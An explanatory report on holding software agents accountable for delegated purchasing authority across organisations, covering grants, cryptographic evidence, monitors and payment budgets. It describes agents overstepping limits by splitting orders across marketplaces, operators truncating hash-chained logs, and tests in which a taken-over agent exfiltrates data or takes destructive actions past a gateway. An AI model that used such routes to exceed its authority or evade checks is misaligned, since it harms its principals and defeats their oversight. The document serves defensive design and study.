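# Accountability for Authority Delegated to Autonomous Software Agents When No Central Enforcer Exists

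## Who grants authority, who uses it and who guards the boundary

Delegated authority is the right to act in someone else's name. Firms have always given it to employees, brokers and lawyers, and now give it to software agents too. These are programs, usually built around a large language model, that plan and carry out tasks with little supervision. Some of this already happens at scale. *Trust Without Trusting* (Kroehl, 2026) cites one marketplace that reports 69,000 trading bots and 165 million transactions worth 50 million dollars, or about 30 cents a transaction.

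Accountability here means that people can show a violation and tie it to whoever caused it, and that the innocent can clear themselves. Within one company, this is mostly a matter of good management. Li and Xia (2026), in *When Agentic Trust Crosses Organizational Boundaries*, call such a setting an administrative trust domain, in which one authority governs the rules, credentials and records and can change them without anyone else's approval. Accountability is harder when an agent crosses into another domain, because the party that has to judge its conduct doesn't control the records, and the party that does may be at fault.

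### The parties

Suppose a firm lets a purchasing agent spend up to 5,000 euros per order and 20,000 euros per month, and only with suppliers on an approved list. The firm is the principal, the party whose authority the agent uses. A second company, the operator, runs the agent and controls its software and cryptographic keys. The agent buys on two marketplaces, one owned by a single company and the other owned jointly by competing firms.

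Each marketplace is a boundary owner, which means it sets the rules of a gate and decides who and what passes. A relying party is anyone who must decide whether to act on another party's claim or record. A supplier is a relying party when it decides whether to ship goods based on the agent's order, and the firm is a relying party when it reads the operator's monthly statement. A party can hold several roles at once. For example, a marketplace is a boundary owner when it admits the agent and a relying party when it accepts the claim that the agent is buying for the firm.

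No party sees everything that happens. Li and Xia describe an agent that renews a cloud service for its company. The cloud provider receives a properly authenticated request but sees neither the employee's original instruction nor the limits on the agent. The same problem arises if the purchasing agent places three orders of 4,000 euros on each of the two marketplaces in one month. Every order is within the limit of 5,000, and each marketplace sees a total of only 12,000, but together the orders come to 24,000, which exceeds the firm's monthly limit by 4,000. Only someone with both sets of orders can tell, and the operator, who has them, may not want to point it out. The firm, in turn, may be tempted to disown a valid order it now regrets.

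### What an agent can do and what it may do

*Governance of Delegated Authority Problem Space Report*, a draft by Bucci and Lu for the Decentralized Identity Foundation (a body that develops identity standards), bases its account on the distinction between capability and authority. Capability is what a system has the technical means to do, and authority is the legitimate right to do it. When an agent breaks a limit, it does something it is able to do but has no permission to do. Software never generates its own authority, which comes from a person or organisation that holds it by role, contract or law.

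If the operator gives the agent a payment card with a limit of 50,000 euros, the agent can place an order for 30,000, but the card does not give it the authority to do so. Good work does not establish authority either, since an agent can find the cheapest supplier in Europe and still have no right to buy there. An order can also respect every limit and still be a bad purchase because the firm set the limits carelessly.

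Human staff rely largely on judgement and professional habit to distinguish what they are allowed to do from what they are able to do. A buyer who is unsure whether a supplier still counts as approved after a change of ownership will probably ask. Bucci and Lu argue that automated systems lack this judgement, so where explicit controls are missing, a system acts up to the limit of what it can do. They also warn that any technical form of a permission captures less than the understanding behind it. "Approved supplier" becomes a list of names in a file, without the reasons for approval.

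Authority normally shrinks each time someone delegates it, which Bucci and Lu call attenuation. For example, a finance director who may commit 50,000 euros can pass on the right to commit 5,000. An essay from the technology publisher O'Reilly separates three questions that a single login tends to blur, and its author is promoting a protocol for this purpose. Authentication establishes which agent is calling, authorisation establishes what it may access, and delegation concerns whether a particular action follows from somebody's instruction and stays within its limits. The purchasing agent could pass the first two checks at a marketplace while making a purchase outside its instructions.

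### Two authorities over one order

The agent needs permission from both the firm and the boundary owner. The firm can delegate authority over its own money, but the boundary owner decides who enters the marketplace. A dispute in the United States shows how the two authorities can conflict.

Perplexity, an AI company, offers a browser named Comet with an assistant that can log into a customer's Amazon account and shop there. Amazon sued, and in March 2026 a federal judge, Maxine Chesney, barred the assistant from the site. She found that it entered accounts “with the Amazon user’s permission, but without authorization by Amazon”, as GeekWire reported in *Judge blocks Perplexity’s AI bot from shopping on Amazon*. On that view, the assistant needed Amazon's authorization as well as the customer's permission.

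The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, lifted the ban on 4 August. The law firm Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains the reasoning. The assistant takes screenshots on the customer's computer and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions for navigating the site. Because Perplexity's machines never contact Amazon's directly, the court held that the customer, not Perplexity, "accessed" Amazon's computers within the meaning of the anti-hacking statutes. The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools* called the ruling the first by a federal appeals court on whether agents acting for users can legally access online platforms.

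That ruling was narrow. The judges assessed only Amazon's chance of success under two computer-crime laws, and they expressly left open claims in contract and tort. The result might differ for an agent that had more autonomy or ran from its maker's servers. The ruling also did not require Amazon to let agents into its store. In September Amazon blocked Muse, an assistant made by Meta, although customers had sent it to shop for them. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that a popup cited the store's conditions of use, to which those customers had agreed. In the Perplexity case, a judge later narrowed Amazon's amended complaint but let the claims about iPhones and iPads proceed, as *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid* (Eslinger, 2026) reported on 1 December.

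The purchasing agent's order is in good standing only if it falls within the firm's 5,000-euro limit and the marketplace has admitted the agent. Neither authority substitutes for the other, and either can be abused. A boundary owner may keep an agent out for sound reasons, such as account security, or for commercial ones. Perplexity has alleged that Amazon objects to shoppers' agents because they do not look at advertising. In the jointly owned marketplace the temptation is even clearer, since whoever controls admission might turn away an agent that buys for a competitor. Kroehl is concerned about this power to exclude because its holder can use it in secret.

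### A provider that everyone trusts

The most direct remedy is to appoint one service that all the parties rely on to identify agents and enforce the rules. Syros, Suri and colleagues (2025) built such a system, SAGA, with a central registry called the Provider. SAGA relies heavily on digital signatures, which work like stamps that only the holder of a secret key can make and anyone can check.

Registration comes first. A person at the firm opens an account, and the Provider uses an outside identity service to confirm that the account belongs to a real person. That person names the agent, generates its keys, and signs a description that links the agent to its owner, device and network address. They submit the description with a batch of one-time keys and a contact policy, which lists the agents that may contact this one. The Provider checks the signatures, confirms that the name and address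 are unique, then stores and signs the entry. Other agents accept the Provider's signature as proof of registration.

Now suppose the purchasing agent wants to reach a marketplace's sales agent:

1. It asks the Provider, which looks up the sales agent's contact policy. Each rule in a policy pairs a pattern of names with a budget of one-time keys, and the most specific matching rule wins. In one sample policy, a particular colleague's calendar agent gets 15 keys, while other calendar agents at the same company get 10.
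2. If a rule matches and the budget is not used up, the Provider hands over the sales agent's details with a single one-time key, and lowers the count by one.
3. The two agents connect directly. By a standard method, the Diffie-Hellman key exchange, each combines its own secret key with the other's public key, and both arrive at the same shared secret.
4. The sales agent uses that secret to encrypt an access token for the buyer. The token carries an expiry time, a maximum number of requests and the buyer's own public key, so it is useless to an agent with a different key.
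5. The buyer attaches the token to every request. When the token runs out, the buyer must go back to the Provider.

Syros and colleagues tested the design against eight kinds of hostile agent. It stopped seven outright. The eighth held a valid token and could do harm until the token expired or reached its quota. The protection added only about 0.165 seconds to tasks that took between 28 and 365 seconds in all, and most of that total was the language model's running time.

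SAGA would not solve the purchasing problem as it stands, because it governs only contact between agents. Its budgets count keys and requests, and its tokens contain no amounts in euros. It also assumes that an agent's owner runs the agent on a personal device, so it does not define a separate role for an operator. A provider for the purchasing agent would also have to see the orders on both marketplaces and keep the running total. That is feasible, but it requires still more trust in the provider.

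Everyone must already trust the Provider to apply contact policies as written, issue keys only when it should, and keep its registries safe from tampering. They must also trust the identity service to check for humans. Syros and colleagues allow the Provider to be "honest-but-curious", meaning that it follows the protocol but may study who contacts whom. In their prototype, the Provider also houses the certificate authority. Laws, Oprea and Nita-Rotaru (2026), two of whom worked on SAGA, confirm in *Attacks and Mitigations for Distributed Governance of Agentic AI under Byzantine Adversaries* that SAGA's guarantees fail if the Provider is dishonest. Their fully replicated replacement achieved only about 1% of the original's throughput on the most common requests.

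### Why the provider may be missing

Rivals would be reluctant to accept even an honest-but-curious provider. Records of who contacts which supplier, and how often, are commercially sensitive, and each co-owner of the second marketplace would worry about a provider close to any of the others. Kroehl accepts that SAGA is strong within one administrative domain but objects that, between domains, it relies on a central party that does not exist. He is describing his own company's alternative, but the objection does not depend on the product. He adds that trust has to last for years, during which people leave, organisations can be bought or forced to surrender their keys, and governments can seize services or shut them down.

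Jurisdiction makes this worse. If the firm, the operator and the marketplaces are in different countries, any provider answers to the courts of one country, and the parties elsewhere must accept that those courts could order it to disclose records or strike off an agent. Each party is subject to some court, but each court has its own territory, and courts work slowly. Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 and thirteen months later was still arguing over which claims could proceed. Some of the disagreement between such companies is about facts. Amazon says Muse appears to capture and store customers' credentials, while Meta says Muse cannot see passwords at all.

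Competing parties can still share a provider, as banks do with card networks, and this is probably the simpler choice when they can agree on one. If they can't agree, nobody can stop every bad order when the agent tries it, and the parties have to rely on evidence that each can check on its own.

### Signatures, hashes, chains and trees

Such evidence rests on a few cryptographic tools, and people regularly credit them with more than they prove.

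A **digital signature** scheme gives its user a pair of keys, one secret and one public. The user signs a message with the secret key, and anyone with the public key can check that the signature matches the message. If the message changes by one character, the check fails. Under the security standard, even an attacker who obtains signatures on messages of their choosing must be unable to produce a valid signature for a new message.

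A valid signature therefore shows which key signed which exact text. It does not show that the text is true or who was holding the key. The operator controls the purchasing agent's keys, so a signed statement that "the agent ordered pumps for 4,000 euros from an approved supplier" proves that the operator's system signed those words, but the supplier may never have been approved. Li and Xia add that a valid signature does not establish completeness either. An operator can disclose one genuine statement and withhold others.

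A **hash** is a short fingerprint of a piece of data. The common function SHA-256 turns any input, from a single order to a whole archive, into 256 bits. The same input always gives the same hash, and finding two different inputs with the same hash is infeasible. If the firm keeps the hash of an order and later receives the order, it can check that the order matches the hash. The hash doesn't show who made the data or whether they are accurate. It also doesn't reliably hide the data. Someone who knows everything about an order except its price can hash the order with each possible price up to 5,000 euros until the result matches, so careful designs add a secret random value to the data before hashing.

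A **hash chain** links records in order. Write $e_i$ for the $i$-th order and $H$ for the hash function. Each link is then

$$h_i = H(h_{i-1} \,\|\, e_i),$$

where the bars mean that one piece of data follows directly on the other, and $h_0$ is a fixed starting value. If the operator alters order 2, then $h_2$ changes, and so does every link after it. A marketplace that noted $h_8$ last week can tell that the first eight records are no longer what they were. The protection depends entirely on that note. An operator that has shown its chain to nobody can change order 2 and recompute the rest in less than a second, and the result will look immaculate.

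Checking a chain from the start also means reading every entry, which the firm may not want a marketplace to do. A **Merkle tree** avoids this. The operator hashes each order separately, then joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, and repeats this until one value remains, the root. Take eight orders, with $H_3$ for the hash of the third and $H_{12}$ for the joint hash of the first two. To prove that the third order is in the tree, the operator supplies the order along with $H_4$, $H_{12}$ and $H_{5678}$. The checker computes

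$$H_{34} = H(H_3 \,\|\, H_4), \qquad H_{1234} = H(H_{12} \,\|\, H_{34}), \qquad \text{root} = H(H_{1234} \,\|\, H_{5678}),$$

and compares the result with the root it already holds. Those three hashes are the inclusion proof. The proof grows very slowly with the number of records: for a million orders it needs only 20 hashes, or 640 bytes, and the checker never reads the other orders.

An inclusion proof shows that a given record is among those under a given root. It cannot show that the operator entered every order, because a purchase the operator left out leaves no gap in the tree. Nor does it show that the operator gave the firm and the marketplace the same root.

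## Stopping an action and proving what happened

Suppose the purchasing agent tries to place an order for 6,000 euros when the firm's limit is 5,000 per order. If software at the operator or the marketplace refuses the order, that is enforcement, because the order never takes effect. If the order goes through and the firm later finds a signed record of it, the firm has evidence. It can complain, cancel or sue, but only after the order has taken effect.

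People confuse stopping an action with proving what happened partly because the same software often does both. The registry that Kroehl describes checks a proposed action against the agent's grant and issues a signed verdict. Kroehl points out that a DENY verdict stops the action only when some party refuses it. If the marketplace never asks for the verdict, or ignores it, the supplier ships the pumps and the DENY is only proof that the order exceeded the agent's grant.

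### What a checkpoint needs

The standard arrangement, which Lampson (2004), in *Computer Security in the Real World*, describes, puts a guard between whoever makes a request and the thing they want to use. The guard establishes who is asking, looks up whether they may do this, and keeps a record of its decisions for a later audit. To stop the 6,000-euro order, a guard needs the following:

1. Every order has to pass through it. If the agent can also order by email, the guard protects very little.
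2. The agent must have no means of altering the guard or its data.
3. The guard needs the rule and the current state. For the limit of 5,000 euros per order, the order itself is enough. For the monthly limit, the guard also needs the total so far.
4. The guard must have the technical power to stop the order, and its owner must have the right to. A marketplace may refuse any order on its own site but has no say over orders on a competitor's.

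Even a guard with all of this cannot enforce every rule. Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, worked out the limits of monitors that watch a program step by step and stop it when it is about to break a rule. Such a monitor can base its decisions only on what the program has done so far, not on what the program will do next or would have done in other circumstances.

Schneider proved that these monitors can enforce only safety properties, which are rules that some bad thing never happens. When a program breaks such a rule, there is a definite moment after which nothing it does can put the breach right. Write $\sigma$ for a run of the program, $\sigma[..i]$ for its first $i$ steps, and $P(\sigma)$ for the statement that the run obeys the rule. The rule is a safety property if, for every run $\sigma$,

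$$\neg P(\sigma) \;\Rightarrow\; \exists i\; \forall \tau:\; \neg P(\sigma[..i]\,\tau),$$

where $\tau$ is any way the run might continue after step $i$.

The monthly limit fits this definition. If $a_k$ is the amount of the $k$-th order in the month, the rule is that $a_1 + \dots + a_n \le 20{,}000$ after every order $n$. A monitor can enforce it by storing the total $s$, letting an order of $a$ euros through only if $s + a \le 20{,}000$, and then adding $a$ to $s$. Schneider calls such a device a security automaton. Basin et al. (2012) also classify access rules that depend on past actions as enforceable by a monitor.

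Some reasonable rules are not safety properties. Schneider gives the example of a seller who has taken a customer's payment. A monitor can stop the seller from doing anything except serving that customer, but it can't make the seller serve them. A seller who has done nothing so far could still do so later, so the breach never becomes final.

Secrecy is hard to enforce for a different reason. Whether the agent's bids gave away the firm's top price depends on how the agent would have bid if that price had been different, and the monitor has only the bids the agent made. In practice, monitors enforce a stricter rule, such as a ban on sending messages after reading a confidential file, which also blocks harmless messages.

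A monitor also cannot enforce some safety properties. If a marketplace must answer within 60 seconds, the breach happens at a definite moment, but the monitor cannot prevent it since it cannot stop time. Evidence is more useful here, because the firm can show when it sent a request, and a marketplace that answered in time can produce a signed acknowledgement.

### Each party can guard what it owns

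Schneider notes that when every event a rule concerns happens at one component, that component can enforce the rule and no other component needs to be trusted. Many rules therefore need no central enforcer. The operator can limit its agent to 5,000 euros per order, the marketplace can refuse agents it has not admitted, and a supplier can decline to ship.

In one form of this, which Kroehl calls operator-local enforcement, a party checks its own agent's actions against its own authorisation and refuses any that fall outside it. The party needs no one else's agreement because it already has authority over the agent. In Kroehl's system, the service that issues verdicts is running, but an operator would have to add code to its own gateway to request a verdict and refuse the action on a DENY.

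He distinguishes this from a network-wide convention that operators would follow voluntarily, so that anyone could check whether a boundary owner applied its own published admission rules. He proposes the Combined Evidence Protocol as such a convention. It produces evidence but does not block anyone. A DENY has the same content in both settings, but under the network-wide convention no party has the right to impose it on everyone else's agents.

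Kroehl argues that the owner of a closed marketplace can already enforce its rules, but outsiders lack a way to check how the owner uses that power. This argument is convincing for rules that concern a single gate, but it doesn't help much with a limit that covers several. The sample grant in his paper allows up to $250,000 per transaction and 20 requests an hour, with no cumulative cap, so an agent could spend $5 million an hour without breaking either limit.

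### A monthly limit across two marketplaces

Call the purchasing agent's two marketplaces A and B, and suppose it places six orders in a month. None exceeds 5,000 euros.

| Order | Marketplace | Amount (€) | Total at A (€) | Total at B (€) | Joint total (€) |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | A | 4,000 | 4,000 | 0 | 4,000 |
| 2 | B | 4,000 | 4,000 | 4,000 | 8,000 |
| 3 | A | 4,000 | 8,000 | 4,000 | 12,000 |
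| 4 | B | 4,000 | 8,000 | 8,000 | 16,000 |
| 5 | A | 4,000 | 12,000 | 8,000 | 20,000 |
| 6 | B | 3,000 | 12,000 | 11,000 | 23,000 |

The sixth order breaks the limit, but neither marketplace has enough information to refuse it. Even if both have a copy of the firm's grant and apply it honestly, the grant doesn't show the total spent so far. *AIP* (2026), a proposed protocol for agent identity and delegation, states that a budget in one of its tokens is a ceiling for that token, and that whoever verifies the token doesn't track cumulative spending. *SoK* (2026), a survey of payments between agents on blockchains, describes authorisation in general as a local filter on single transactions, which an agent can get around by splitting or repeating payments.

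If the firm adds up the receipts from both marketplaces, it gets 12,000 + 11,000 = 23,000 euros, which is 3,000 over the 20,000 limit. It doesn't need a complete set of receipts to show this. As long as the ones it has are genuine, distinct and not for cancelled orders, a missing receipt could only make the excess larger. Receipts that add up to 18,000 euros, however, would not show that the agent had kept to the limit, since it might also have ordered from a third marketplace.

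The firm could avoid the problem by giving each marketplace its own limit of 10,000 euros. Each could then enforce its limit alone, and the total could never exceed 20,000. But A would refuse the fifth order, which the firm would have allowed, and B would refuse the sixth, so the agent would end the month with 4,000 euros unspent. A stricter rule can be enforced with less information, but it also blocks purchases the firm would accept.

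To enforce the actual limit, somebody has to hold the joint total and update it correctly. *Provable Authority* (2026) gives the example of two requests for 4,000 dollars each that arrive together when 5,000 remains. If the software reads the balance for both before it records either, both pass. *AESP* (2026), a design for agents that make payments, avoids this by checking the budget and reserving the money in a single step, during which it handles no other request. It releases the reservation only if signing the payment fails, because the agent could still send a signed payment later. In *TrustBound* (2026), if a task has claimed 300 dollars of a 500-dollar travel budget and someone then cancels the allowance, the 300 dollars also stay reserved, since the work may be in progress or the money already spent.

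The total doesn't have to sit with a party that everyone trusts. The firm's own payment provider can hold the agent to the limit on both marketplaces, provided the agent has no other way to pay. In *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026), software on the agent's side first reserves an amount $r_j$ in a ledger, then asks the provider for a payment instruction, such as a single-use virtual card, with a limit $u_j$ no higher than $r_j$. The provider promises that the charges $a_j$ will stay within that limit. So if the reservations add up to no more than the budget $B$,

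$$\sum_j a_j \;\le\; \sum_j u_j \;\le\; \sum_j r_j \;\le\; B.$$

With $B = 20{,}000$, the first five orders reserve the full amount, so the software never obtains a card for the sixth. The design never lowers a reservation, so if a 4,000-euro order costs only 3,500, the other 500 euros stay reserved.

AP2, an existing protocol for payments by agents, already supports part of this approach. It sends the payment companies the authorisation that contains the budget, and sends the merchant a separate one for the purchase. According to *ActWithin* (2026), version 0.2 already specifies cumulative budgets. Under this arrangement, a party is still guarding its own money. The marketplaces don't have to trust the firm's payment provider to keep the firm's budget, and they don't learn from the provider what the agent buys elsewhere. This arrangement doesn't help with purchases on credit, where the agent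 commits the firm before any money moves.

### What evidence makes possible

To prove what happened, somebody has to record the action when it happens, and the record has to reach a person who has a reason to check it and is not controlled by the party it might incriminate. For the 3,000 euros, the firm needs receipts from both marketplaces. If only the operator ever has both receipts, nobody else will discover the breach, even though it is on record.

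*PeerReview* (Haeberlen, Kouznetsov and Druschel, 2007) gives a small example with the same structure. A computer has 10 units of storage. It grants 5 to one client and, before getting them back, grants 8 to another. Each grant looks fine to the client that receives it, and the clients can discover that the computer has promised 13 units only by comparing their grants. The PeerReview system makes each computer keep a tamper-evident log that others can check against the computer's expected behaviour.

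Once the firm has the receipts, it can do several things that it couldn't do before:

- It can withdraw the grant or change operators, and other customers who see the receipts can refuse to deal with the operator too.
- It can repair some of the damage, for example by cancelling the sixth order if the goods have not shipped.
- It can claim compensation from the operator.
- Marketplace B can clear itself by showing that its own total never passed 11,000 euros.

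Honest parties have a reason to keep records because the records can clear them of blame. For example, a supplier with a signed order can hold a firm to a purchase it now wants to disown. Haeberlen and colleagues include clearing the innocent in their definition of accountability, alongside the eventual detection of faults.

The paper also describes its system's limits. The system detects a fault only after the fault has affected some correctly working computer. A computer that ignores a message looks the same as one on a slow connection, so the others can suspect it but can't prove a fault. The system can't verify reports about the outside world, such as a weather station's claim of a gale during a light breeze. It also can't expose conduct that obeys the rules but defeats their purpose, such as contributing nothing to a storage-sharing scheme that allows it. Similarly, receipts will not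 expose a purchasing agent that buys overpriced pumps from an approved supplier.

### Harm that nobody can undo

The more serious objection is that evidence may come too late. Haeberlen and colleagues concede that accountability alone is not enough where faults have serious and irrecoverable effects, such as deleting every copy of a file or dispensing cash from a machine. Compensation can't restore a deleted file, and an operator with no money can't pay it.

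This problem is worse when the agent acts quickly. If a faulty agent places an order for 4,000 euros every hour and the firm compares receipts once a day, the agent may have spent 96,000 euros before anyone notices. Checking every hour would cut the loss to about one order, but the firm would then be close to running a checkpoint.

How much evidence is worth therefore depends on the action, and on whether anyone was in a position to refuse it.

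| Action | Can anyone undo it? | Who can refuse it beforehand? |
|---|---|---|
| Ordering pumps that have not shipped | Usually, by cancelling | Operator, marketplace, supplier |
| Paying a supplier by card | Often, through a refund or a dispute | Operator, firm's payment provider |
| Sending cryptocurrency | Only if the recipient sends it back | Whoever controls the signing key |
| Dispensing cash | Only if the bank finds the person and recovers the money | The bank |
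| Emailing a confidential price list to a competitor | No | Operator, if all mail passes through its gateway |
| Deleting every copy of a file | No | Whoever stores the copies |
| Turning an agent away from a marketplace | The owner can admit it later, but the deal may be gone | Nobody outside the marketplace |

For the price list and the deleted file, the operator or the storage company should refuse the action before it happens, and a good log is a poor substitute. But when the marketplace turns an agent away, no outsider can overrule it on the spot, so if the owner breaks its own admission rules, the others can only respond with evidence of what it did.

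### The argument from deterrence

Lampson argues that ordinary security relies more on police than on locks. Most houses are easy to break into, but they are protected because burglars get caught often enough to make burglary unprofitable. Locks only have to keep out the casual intruder. A wrongdoer compares the gain with the risk, which is the severity of the punishment multiplied by its probability. Perfect defences exist, such as safe deposit boxes, but they are so expensive and inconvenient that people use them only for things they rarely need.

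The same calculation applies to the operator. If it earns a 2% commission, the extra 3,000 euros bring it 60 euros. If the firm joins up the receipts in one month out of ten, a penalty above 600 euros makes the breach unprofitable on average. If the firm does so every month, any penalty above 60 euros is enough, so better evidence can replace harsher penalties.

Deterrence assumes that somebody weighs the penalty against the gain. A software agent that misreads its instructions will overspend regardless of the fine, but penalties can make the operator's staff more careful about how they build and supervise it. Penalties have little effect on a thief with stolen keys or an operator that is about to close down.

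Lampson makes an exception for national security, where the stakes are higher and no police or courts can punish an attacker, so avoiding mistakes matters more. Companies that trade across borders are somewhere in between, because they have courts, but slow ones. Deterrence works only to the extent that a finding has consequences, whether through a court, a forfeited deposit or exclusion from a market.

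Preventing an action can also be more dangerous than allowing it. *Automated Verification of Accountability in Security Protocols* (Künnemann, Esiyok and Backes, 2018) describes a hospital in which a monitor controls access to patient records. If a doctor asks for the file of another doctor's patient, the monitor allows it and logs the request. In an emergency, a refusal could harm the patient far more than an unnecessary look at the file. Death and the loss of privacy are both irreversible, so the risk of irreversible harm is not always a reason to block an action.

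The hospital still enforces one condition. Its monitor carries out a request only if the doctor has signed it, so every exceptional access records the name of a key holder. Künnemann and colleagues assume that everyone can trust the monitor. That is reasonable for a hospital, but competing companies would first have to agree on who runs the monitor.

### A gateway inside one company

A recent design combines strict enforcement with logging, within a single organisation. Muruaga (2026), in *Bounded Agents*, puts a gateway between an agent and every tool it uses. The gateway is separate from the language model, so text that misleads the model can't switch it off. Before each action it checks six things:

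- whether the agent has a verified identity;
- whether the action is within the agent's permissions and budgets, and doesn't complete a forbidden combination with earlier actions;
- whether the request belongs to this particular task, to prevent the reuse of an old one;
- whether a high-impact action has the approval it needs;
- whether the gateway can reach the store where it keeps evidence;
- whether the action fits the purpose declared at the start.

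If any check fails, the gateway blocks the action. The rule about combinations covers a case that checks on single permissions miss: an agent allowed to read confidential documents and send external email could use the two together to leak a document. The evidence check makes logging a condition of acting, like the signature in the hospital. The gateway commits a record before the action runs and links the records in a hash chain.

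To test the design, Muruaga assumed that an attacker had already taken over the model. In 609 pairings of a task with an attack, he inserted the attacker's action after the first legitimate step. Attempts to smuggle data out succeeded in 75% to 100% of cases without the gateway, depending on the setting, and in none with it. The success rate fell from 38.6% to 4.0% for destructive actions, and from 90.5% to 12.1% for unwanted changes, such as false calendar entries. Most of the attacks that still worked used the same type of action as the legitimate task, so the gateway couldn't distinguish them from it.

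A second set of tests shows how much the gateway's protection depends on the rules that people write. The gateway blocked all 544 attempts to steal data, but when Muruaga removed one pair from the list of forbidden combinations, 39.9% got through. Even with the full list, about 60% of the attacks that needed only one permitted action succeeded. In a separate test, the protection also reduced the share of legitimate tasks that agents completed, by 8.6 percentage points when a simulated human could approve high-impact actions and by 13.9 points when nobody could. All the tests were synthetic, and Muruaga designed the most demanding attacks himself.

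As it stands, the gateway would not catch the 3,000 euros. Its budgets cover things like irreversible actions and computing cost, but not monthly spending, and it does not track past actions across sessions. In one test, the agent read the data in one session and sent it in another, and the gateway did not block it. The operator could add a counter that keeps a total for the whole month, and is well placed to do so because it runs the agent on both marketplaces.

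Muruaga assumes that no attacker can tamper with the gateway, the policy settings, the approval service or the evidence store. That makes sense when the operator is protecting itself from its own agent. But if the firm suspects the operator, the operator controls all four. The firm must take it on trust that the gateway was running, that it applied the limits the firm had set, and that the agent had no other route to the marketplaces. The claim that every action left a record depends on the same assumptions.

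The hash chain doesn't remove this dependence. Muruaga acknowledges that someone can cut off the end of the chain without leaving a trace in the rest. The operator could drop the record of the sixth order and show the firm a flawless log of the first five. To detect this, someone outside the operator must already hold the latest hash.

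## Recording what the agent was allowed to do

A record of the purchasing agent's orders can prove a breach only if the firm can also prove what limits it set. If the limits exist only in an email or in a "yes" typed into a chat window, the operator can claim to have understood them differently. The firm needs a grant, which is a signed statement of what the agent may do, for whom, within what limits and until when.

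### The parts of a grant

Kroehl (2026), in *Agent Authorization Envelope (AAE)*, proposes a format with three compulsory blocks. The mandate lists the actions the agent may take, the constraints limit those actions, and the validity block sets a start and an end. The issuer signs all three as one document, which also names the agent that may use it. For Monday 5 October 2026, the firm's grant could look like this, without the outer wrapper and signature:

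```json
{
  "mandate": {
    "actions": ["read", "order", "delegate"],
    "purpose": "Buy pumps and spare parts for the workshop",
    "principal_did": "did:example:firm",
    "delegation_policy": { "max_depth": 1 }
  },
  "constraints": {
    "max_transaction_value": { "value": 5000, "currency": "EUR", "required": true },
    "allowed_domains": { "value": ["market-a.example", "market-b.example"], "required": true },
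    "approved_suppliers": { "value": ["S17", "S22", "S31"], "required": true },
    "monthly_total": { "value": 20000, "currency": "EUR", "required": false }
  },
  "validity": {
    "not_before": "2026-10-05T06:00:00Z",
    "not_after": "2026-10-05T18:00:00Z"
  }
}
```

Kroehl defines constraints on the value of a transaction, the websites an agent may contact and the rate of its actions. Issuers can add others, as the firm does here for suppliers and the monthly total. A marketplace that doesn't recognise or can't evaluate a required constraint must reject the whole grant. It may ignore a constraint the issuer marked as not required.

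Neither marketplace can check the monthly limit. If the firm marked it as required, an honest marketplace would have to reject the grant, and the agent could buy nothing. The firm therefore marks the limit as optional and relies on its payment provider to enforce it. The entry is still useful as evidence that the operator had the limit in writing.

Kroehl's format is an Internet-Draft, a working document of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards. Such drafts expire after six months and have no authority as standards. Kroehl submitted the first version to the independent submissions stream in May 2026, and the stream's editor removed it on 24 July. Version 02, from September, expires on 10 March 2027.

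### How a marketplace applies the grant

The basic rule is to refuse by default. If the agent tries to return a pump, the marketplace refuses because "return" isn't a listed action. It also refuses if it can't complete the check, such as when it can't read an amount.

Kroehl lets the issuer add finer rules to the mandate, each of which allows, holds or forbids one type of action. A rule that forbids an action overrides one that allows it. If the firm's purchasing department adds a rule that allows orders for chemicals and its safety officer adds one that forbids them, the marketplace must refuse those orders. The marketplace ignores any conditions attached to a forbidding rule, so the rule covers the whole type of action. The firm therefore has to express its limit as permission for orders up to 5,000 euros, because a ban on orders above that amount would forbid all orders.

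A holding rule makes an order wait for a decision. The firm approves a held order, or overrules a refusal, by signing a separate record that applies only to that order. The original verdict stays unchanged. The marketplace checks the signature against a key in the mandate, so the company that runs the checking service can't approve the order on the firm's behalf.

Every grant must also have an expiry time. Kroehl recommends that grants for high-value actions last minutes to hours. The firm's grant lasts 12 hours, so the firm has to issue a new one each working day.

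Someone who copies the grant can't use it without the agent's secret key. Before accepting an order, the marketplace sends the agent a fresh random value, and the agent signs it together with the grant's identifier.

### Passing part of the authority on

Suppose the purchasing agent delegates buying seals to a sub-agent, with a limit of 2,000 euros per order. The purchasing agent signs a second grant with its own key, which the operator controls. An agent can only narrow the authority it passes on, so the sub-agent may do only what both grants allow.

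| | Firm's grant to the purchasing agent | Purchasing agent's grant to the sub-agent | What the sub-agent may do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions | read, order, delegate | read, order | read, order |
| Limit per order | €5,000 | €2,000 | €2,000 |
| Marketplaces | A, B | A | A |
| Suppliers | S17, S22, S31 | S17, S22 | S17, S22 |
| Valid on 5 October (UTC) | 06:00–18:00 | 08:00–12:00 | 08:00–12:00 |

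At 10:00 the sub-agent sends marketplace A an order for 1,800 euros, along with both grants. The marketplace then works through the chain:

1. It verifies the firm's signature on the firm's grant and the purchasing agent's signature on the sub-agent's grant.
2. It confirms that the agent named in the firm's grant is the one that signed the sub-agent's grant. It also hashes the firm's grant and compares the result with the hash in the sub-agent's grant, so nobody can substitute a more generous original.
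3. It checks that the firm allowed delegation. The firm set a maximum depth of 1, so the sub-agent can't pass its authority on again.
4. It compares the two grants line by line. Write $A_i$ for the actions in grant $i$, $L_i$ for the limit and $[b_i, e_i]$ for the period. The result is

$$A = A_1 \cap A_2, \qquad L = \min(5000,\, 2000) = 2000, \qquad [b, e] = [\max(b_1, b_2),\, \min(e_1, e_2)].$$

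5. It has the sub-agent sign a fresh random value to prove that it holds its key.
6. It compares the order with the result. The amount, the marketplace and the time all fit, so if the supplier is S17 or S22, the marketplace accepts the order.

Suppose the purchasing agent had given the sub-agent a limit of 6,000 euros. Kroehl's rules would require the marketplace to reject the chain, because the purchasing agent's own limit was 5,000. Even the order for 1,800 euros would fail. Both signatures would still be valid, but the rules don't let the marketplace simply apply the lower limit. The rejected grant would also be useful evidence that a key under the operator's control was used to sign for more than the firm allowed.

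Lowering the limit per order doesn't cap total spending. The purchasing agent could create ten sub-agents with limits of 2,000 euros each, and every chain would pass, no matter how many orders they placed.

### A grant that includes the operator's instructions

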